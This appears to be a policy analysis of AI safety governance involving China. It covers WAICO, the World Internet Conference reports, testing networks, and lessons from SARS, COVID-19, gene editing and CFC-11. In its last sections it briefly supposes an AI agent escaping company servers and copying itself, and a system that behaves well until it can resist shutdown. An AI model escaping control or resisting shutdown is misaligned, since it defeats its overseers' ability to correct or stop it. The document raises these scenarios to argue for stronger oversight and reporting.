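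China is not a member of the international network of testing institutes, which includes Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. The network has run joint tests of AI agents and, in February 2026, published points of agreement on how to run automated tests. Chinese experts have criticised the arrangement. The World Internet Conference's 2025 report complained that only a small group of countries took part in cross-border safety tests, according to AI Safety in China. Its 2026 report was friendlier, listing the network among the bodies making progress. If the network invited CnAISDA to observe a joint test, CnAISDA's answer would show whether China's complaint was really about being left out.

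China also did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it, The Next Web reported. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". These commitments sound close to what China has asked for since 2025. The United States, Google and Meta did not sign either, so China's absence is only weak evidence that it objects to the content.

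### The World Internet Conference reports

The most detailed Chinese-hosted proposals on severe risk come from the World Internet Conference, an annual event that the CAC organises. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk, led its 2025 expert report, to which about 40 specialists contributed. They warned that AI could threaten "even human survival" and proposed a system centred on the United Nations. Countries would jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive work on missiles and on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They would also share testing tools and agree on emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments or stopping a model's deployment.

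That last proposal goes further than anything the Chinese government has offered. AI Safety in China said the report might influence the CAC, but noted that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

The 2026 report focuses more on practical mechanisms. It calls for developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and the option of rolling a model back or shutting it down. It recommends checking a company's promises by reading its commitments, observing how its models behave, and using technical verification. For emergencies, it cites a World Health Organization exercise in April 2026 in which several countries rehearsed their response to an outbreak. It also calls for joint research on losing control of superintelligent AI, although it describes the conditions that could lead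 to such a catastrophe as poorly understood and ranks misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as more pressing for now.

The same report assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks by 31 August 2026, using 22 indicators in six groups: institutions, technical testing, verification, monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. It gave each country one of five grades on each indicator, and the top two meant "relatively stable arrangements".

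| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries with stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Watching for signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Taking part in international bodies and sharing test methods | More than half |
| Responding to emergencies and learning from them | About 40% |
| Red-teaming and safety audits | Under 40% |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Under 30% |
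| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Limiting risks and permissions when deploying AI | About a fifth |

Many more countries have joined international bodies than have a way to warn each other. This is equally awkward for China, whose main contribution in 2026 was another international body, and for Western governments, which have held summits since 2023.

The assessment has some serious limits. It relies on public information, so a confidential channel between a regulator and a developer might not count. It measures whether an arrangement exists and seems stable, not whether it works, so a hotline that nobody answers could receive a good grade. Only three of the 24 countries are in the combined lower-middle- and low-income group, so that group's results are fragile. On verification, for example, three countries and three indicators give nine grades, so changing one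 grade moves the result by 11 percentage points. The assessment warns against using the sample to rank countries or draw conclusions about those outside it.

Counting countries equally also hides which ones pose the most risk. If a sample had one country that builds frontier models and 23 that don't, and only those 23 set up incident reporting, the share of countries with reporting would be 96%. Yet the developers most likely to lose control of a system would still have nobody to report incidents to.

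### Inclusion, dilution or rival blocs?

China's supporters say its rule-making includes countries that other efforts ignore. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, argues that AI governance is fragmented, lags behind the technology and badly under-represents developing countries. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW was more detached, saying China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

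There is a good safety argument for including these countries, though Chinese officials seldom make it. An attacker can rent servers almost anywhere, and the first patients with an engineered disease could turn up at a hospital in Togo. Suppose a criminal group works through servers in three countries, and a warning from any one of them would be enough to alert the rest. If each country independently has a one in four chance of having a working reporting system, the chance that at least one does is 58%. If each has a one in two chance, it is 88%. The new American chip rule is also meant to control who gets advanced chips in countries including two WAICO members, Indonesia and Brazil, so their data centres may matter for frontier training too.

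In an essay summarised by AI Safety in China, Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, writes that rivalry between the great powers makes it hard for developing countries to use biological databases they need for safety. A laboratory without that data would have more trouble recognising a dangerous sequence. The best defence of WAICO's priorities is that giving developing countries access to such data would both build their capacity and help prevent catastrophes.

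Critics reply that broad bodies give less attention to catastrophic risks. A government with unreliable electricity has more urgent worries than an AI escaping human control, and an organisation that needs its consent will spend more time on those worries. Requiring consensus also makes strict rules harder to adopt. Suppose each member has a 95% chance (an invented number) of accepting a strict testing rule, independently of the others. A group of ten would agree about 60% of the time, and a group of 38 only about 14% of the time. Real governments influence each other, and many WAICO members would probably follow China if it pushed hard for a rule, so the difference between small and large groups should be smaller in practice.

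The published plans for WAICO support the critics. But small groups of rich countries have also become vaguer. The network of testing institutes dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris Call needed agreement from only six countries and still set no common limits on risk. The size of a group therefore only partly explains why its commitments are vague. Governments of all kinds find it easier to agree that a risk is worrying than to agree on a rule that would slow down their own companies.

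Dilution does harm only if it displaces something better. There is currently no strict global agreement for WAICO to weaken, and the United States argued in Geneva against heavy regulation. The danger would be greater if other countries proposed such an agreement and China replied that WAICO was already handling the issue.

A narrower forum can avoid trade-offs between safety and access to computing power. China recently held a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the chemical weapons treaty. This forum avoids the trade-off because its members already agree on what they want to prevent.

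The third worry is that China and the United States will each form a bloc with its own rules, leaving gaps between them. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a policy briefing, describes two diverging paths, with China working through WAICO and open-source AI and the United States through export controls. If the blocs kept separate incident records, an AI agent that shut down hospitals in Poland from servers in Kazakhstan could appear in both without anyone noticing that it was the same agent. A company might also get a product approved in one bloc after it failed a safety test in the other.

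Countries have not yet split into closed blocs over AI governance. Brazil and Indonesia signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the WAICO agreement, and CCTV News reported that WAICO members remain free to cooperate with anyone else. The blocs would become more closed if Washington made access to American chips depend on staying out of WAICO, or if WAICO wrote testing standards that results from countries outside it could not satisfy.

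The evidence so far supports the critics' account of WAICO's plans, while the argument for inclusion rests mostly on what the organization could do. Inclusion would help most against misuse, which can originate or cause harm in any country. It would help much less against loss of control, at least while so few countries have companies that could cause it.

WAICO's first budget and work programme should provide better evidence. If they include staff for testing or incident response, the charge of dilution weakens. The World Internet Conference plans to publish its report every year, so researchers could also check whether WAICO members improve their incident reporting faster than similar non-members. They would need a few years of data and a larger sample, with far more than three poorer countries.

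Incident reports could provide an earlier test. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has published a common format for reporting AI incidents, which countries can adapt to their own policies. The 2026 World Internet Conference report recommends drawing on it. If WAICO adopted a compatible format, officials in Kazakhstan and Poland could tell when they were dealing with the same attack. Adopting one would take little effort and wouldn't constrain anyone's AI development, so a refusal would be hard to explain except by rivalry.

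## What does China's record with other dangerous technologies suggest?

China's central government has usually acted forcefully once a danger became undeniable, but it has often found out late, partly because of its own secrecy. No AI system has caused a catastrophe so far, so gene editing, epidemics, banned chemicals and nuclear power are among the few tests of how the Chinese state handles rare and severe risks. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of CNAS (2023), an American think tank, drew on a similar history to warn that AI would not be the first case in which Beijing's hurry "invited disaster".

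### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. China already had rules against this. In 2003 the health ministry had banned gene editing as an infertility treatment, in guidelines it wrote after another risky experiment led to a pregnancy. *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* notes that such guidelines are harder to enforce than legislation.

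He Jiankui evaded the rules for more than two years. According to the National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019), he assembled a team in June 2016, forged ethics documents, recruited eight couples and replaced volunteers' blood test results with those of healthy people. Two women became pregnant.

The official investigation blamed only He Jiankui, according to Scientific American's *Scientist behind "CRISPR Babies" Fired by University*. But *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) also found failures of oversight. The institution's ethics committee had not followed the rules, and several agencies had overlapping duties, so each could leave a problem to the others. An investigation that blames only one person makes such weaknesses harder to fix.

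In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine without a licence, since the criminal law had no specific offence for implanting edited embryos. In March 2021 a new article made this a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases (quoted in Xue and Shang, 2022, *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*). On paper this is stricter than American federal law, which withholds funding and stops the drug regulator from considering applications for such trials.

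Broader rules took much longer. China circulated a draft regulation on new medical techniques in 2019, but the final version came into force only in May 2026. The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025) requires researchers to show that a technique is safe in laboratory and animal studies before they try it on people, and to stop if the risks become uncontrollable. No Chinese rule requires similar proof from a company before it puts a powerful AI model to work on its own servers. A hospital's own committees still approve each medical trial, and the hospital then tells the national health authority within five working days. Somebody who forged those approvals today would have to deceive both a top-ranked hospital and the national authority.

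### SARS and COVID-19

The first SARS patient probably fell ill in Guangdong province in mid-November 2002. Health experts finished a report on the disease on 27 January 2003 and marked it "top secret". According to the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), nobody authorized to open it was available for three days. China's 1989 law on infectious diseases didn't list SARS, so local officials had no legal duty to report it. Under state secrecy rules, doctors and journalists could also be prosecuted for discussing an outbreak before the health ministry announced it.

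Beijing's city government hid SARS cases from the Party leadership until April. On 2 April the State Council declared the disease under "effective control". A retired military surgeon then accused the health minister of lying, and *Time* magazine published the accusation a week later. The leadership changed course, mobilised the whole country and brought the disease under control by late June.

In 2004 China created a system for reporting pneumonia of unknown cause, to catch the next such disease early. Xiang, Song and colleagues tested the system in two hospitals in 2016 (*Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*, 2019). Over three months, 335 patients met the official definition, but doctors reported none of them. In 76% of the interviews about these cases, the doctor had never heard of the system. National training on it had ended in 2008.

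Better training alone might not have helped, because the definition was so broad that full compliance would have produced hundreds of thousands of reports a year. During a bird flu outbreak in 2013, China let doctors report directly, without a committee's approval. It received 1,118 reports in five weeks, more than in the previous ten years, then returned to the old procedure because laboratories couldn't keep up. AI incident reporting could also fail if engineers don't know about TC260's voluntary emergency guide, or if there are too many reports to investigate.

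Between SARS and COVID-19, China's science improved more than its reporting of outbreaks. Huang writes in *China’s Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak* that scientists identified the new virus in less than two weeks, compared with more than four months for SARS. A doctor in Wuhan had raised the alarm on 27 December 2019, and Beijing sent experts four days later. But local officials made the criteria for reporting so strict that they excluded most suspected cases, and the direct reporting system did not work from 10 to 24 January. Wuhan's health commission published no updates during the city's annual political meetings.

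On 20 January a senior expert announced on television that the virus spread between people. Three days later the government locked down Wuhan, a city of 10 million, but about five million people had already left. Huang cites an estimate that decisive measures two weeks earlier would have prevented 86% of China's cases.

Huang mainly blames local officials, partly because Beijing dismissed leaders in Wuhan and Hubei province but nobody senior at national level. This is weak evidence, since Beijing chose whom to dismiss. On 3 January the National Health Commission itself told laboratories to hand over or destroy their virus samples. Three government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by that day, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Officials Faced ‘Considerable Frustration’ With China’s Delays*, but China did not release it until 11 January. ABC 17 News' *China and WHO acted too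 slowly to contain Covid-19, says independent panel* reported that an international review panel faulted both "local and national health authorities". After the emergency, the national government also helped to limit what it and others could learn about the virus's origin. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that laboratories had been closed and that China had barred researchers from leaving the country.

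Other governments had less excuse for delay, because they could see what was happening in Wuhan. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) concluded that most countries still did too little after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The United States had the highest score on a global index of preparedness, but the panel found that such rankings bore no relation to how well countries contained the virus. That is a reason to be careful with similar scorecards for AI.

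### Illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, banned its production from 2010, but emissions began to rise in 2013. American scientists discovered the increase in 2018, and Science News' *A drop in CFC emissions puts the hole in the ozone layer* reports that about half of the illegal pollution came from eastern China. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) studied the region's emissions using air measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, so the researchers did not need China's permission.

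It is unclear whether the central government knew about the illegal production before 2018. After the findings became public, it announced new inspections and stricter enforcement. Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline* reports that global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes in a single year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the decline. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* calls the illegal production the treaty's first known substantive violation.

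Western companies have evaded environmental rules too. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and European regulators missed it for years until researchers in the United States measured the exhaust on the road.

### A nuclear plant with damaged fuel

Nuclear power is the most reassuring case, although the best-documented incident was minor. In June 2021, CNN reported that the US government was assessing a possible leak at the Taishan plant in Guangdong. Within days, the Chinese regulator said that about five of the more than 60,000 fuel rods in one of the plant's reactors were probably damaged. Radioactive gas had built up in the reactor's cooling water, but none had escaped, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel failure confirmed at Taishan 1*.

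The regulator called this common and pointed out that the plant was designed to allow for far more damage. Taishan's rate works out to 83 leaking rods per million, about six times the 2006 global average of about 14. One reactor is too small a sample to show poor safety, and such leaks pose little danger. World Nuclear News' *CGN takes Taishan 1 offline following fuel failure* reported that the operator later shut the reactor down anyway.

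Limits on radioactivity in the cooling water were already in place, and the operator appears to have followed them. News still reached the public through an American broadcaster and Framatome, the French company that designed the reactor. Secrecy has been worse in some democracies. In Japan, for example, Tokyo Electric Power Company admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety records, nine years before the disaster at its Fukushima plant.

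### Late warning, fast reaction

Leaving out Taishan, where no accident occurred, the cases show long delays before the centre took decisive action and much shorter ones afterwards.

| Case | From the start to decisive central action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Gene-edited babies | 29 months | Prison sentences after 13 months; a new crime after 27 |
| SARS | About 5 months | Disease under control in about 10 weeks |
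| COVID-19 | About 7 weeks from the first known illness | Wuhan locked down in 3 days |
| CFC-11 | About 5 years | A large fall in emissions within about a year |

These cases are famous because something went wrong, and dangers that officials stop quietly seldom become case studies, so they exaggerate how often early warning fails. The pneumonia reporting system that failed in 2016 had previously helped China detect several new strains of bird flu in people.

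Still, the delays have causes that also exist in AI. Local officials who want promotion have reason to hide bad news and protect growth. The China Media Project expects the same in AI, saying that the economic goals of companies and provincial governments often override safety. Censorship makes the delays worse. In the first weeks of COVID-19, police in Wuhan disciplined health workers for allegedly spreading false information, and censors deleted posts about a mysterious pneumonia. The CAC would need to hear about an AI accident quickly, but it is also responsible for removing alarming posts from the internet.

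A legal deadline wouldn't solve this by itself. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* notes that most countries have agreed to report serious outbreaks within 24 hours of identifying them. A local government can avoid the deadline by not confirming an outbreak. The AI incident channel with the United States would have the same weakness even if the two governments agreed on a deadline, because Beijing can't pass on a warning it hasn't received.

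### If the first failure can't be undone

A fast reaction helps most when the damage is reversible or grows slowly. The ozone layer can recover from a few years of illegal emissions. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI agent escapes from a company's servers and the number of copies doubles every day. After three days there would be 8 copies, which engineers could probably find. After 24 days, the time between the first warning from a doctor in Wuhan and the announcement on television, there would be nearly 17 million, if the agent found enough computers. Locking down Chinese data centres would then be too late, especially if some of the copies were abroad.

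China's record is more encouraging if smaller accidents come first. After a fatal crash involving an AI-assisted car, Chinese regulators delayed mass production of self-driving cars and gave only two manufacturers limited approval for further testing, according to the OECD's *China Delays Mass Production of Self-Driving Cars After Fatal AI Crash* (2025). If an AI agent escaped and did modest damage, Beijing might likewise regulate unreleased models within months. Responding to accidents would not help against a system that behaved well until it was capable enough to resist being shut down, or against a criminal whose first engineered virus worked.

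The lessons of an accident can also fade, as they did after SARS. An AI reporting system would need regular exercises, a narrow definition of what to report, and a way for engineers to contact national officials without their employer's permission.

### How far the comparisons hold

AI development is harder to observe from abroad than CFC-11 emissions, which a station in South Korea can measure when the gas blows across the sea. No foreign instrument can detect a dangerous model on a private server in Hangzhou. The CFC-11 case is a fair guide to open-weight releases, because foreigners can test them. An accident during training would be more like He Jiankui's secret experiment.

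Nuclear power companies and AI companies face different commercial incentives. The Taishan nuclear plant has state-owned operators and a French shareholder, which holds a 30% stake and had its own reasons to ask questions. Chinese AI companies compete to release models every few months, and few have a foreign partner with similar access. A good nuclear record is therefore weak evidence that China would control AI laboratories equally well.

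The comparison with epidemics may be too pessimistic in one respect. During SARS, the health ministry was bureaucratically weak, and its minister had no seat on the Politburo. The CAC is much closer to the top leadership, so it could pass on a warning faster. An AI accident might also involve one company rather than hundreds of hospitals. But it would then have fewer witnesses, which would make it easier to hide.

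Rivalry with the United States could weaken China's response to a warning about AI. Beijing lost little by jailing He Jiankui or closing illegal chemical plants, but stopping a leading AI company could set back a national priority. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that China's balance between control and growth in AI has shifted with how strong it believes it is. A warning might therefore get a weaker response if it came when China felt it was falling behind. However, the leadership accepted the enormous expense of the Wuhan lockdown and later measures once it was convinced of the danger. The evidence then was hospitals full of patients, whereas an AI developer might have only a worrying test result.
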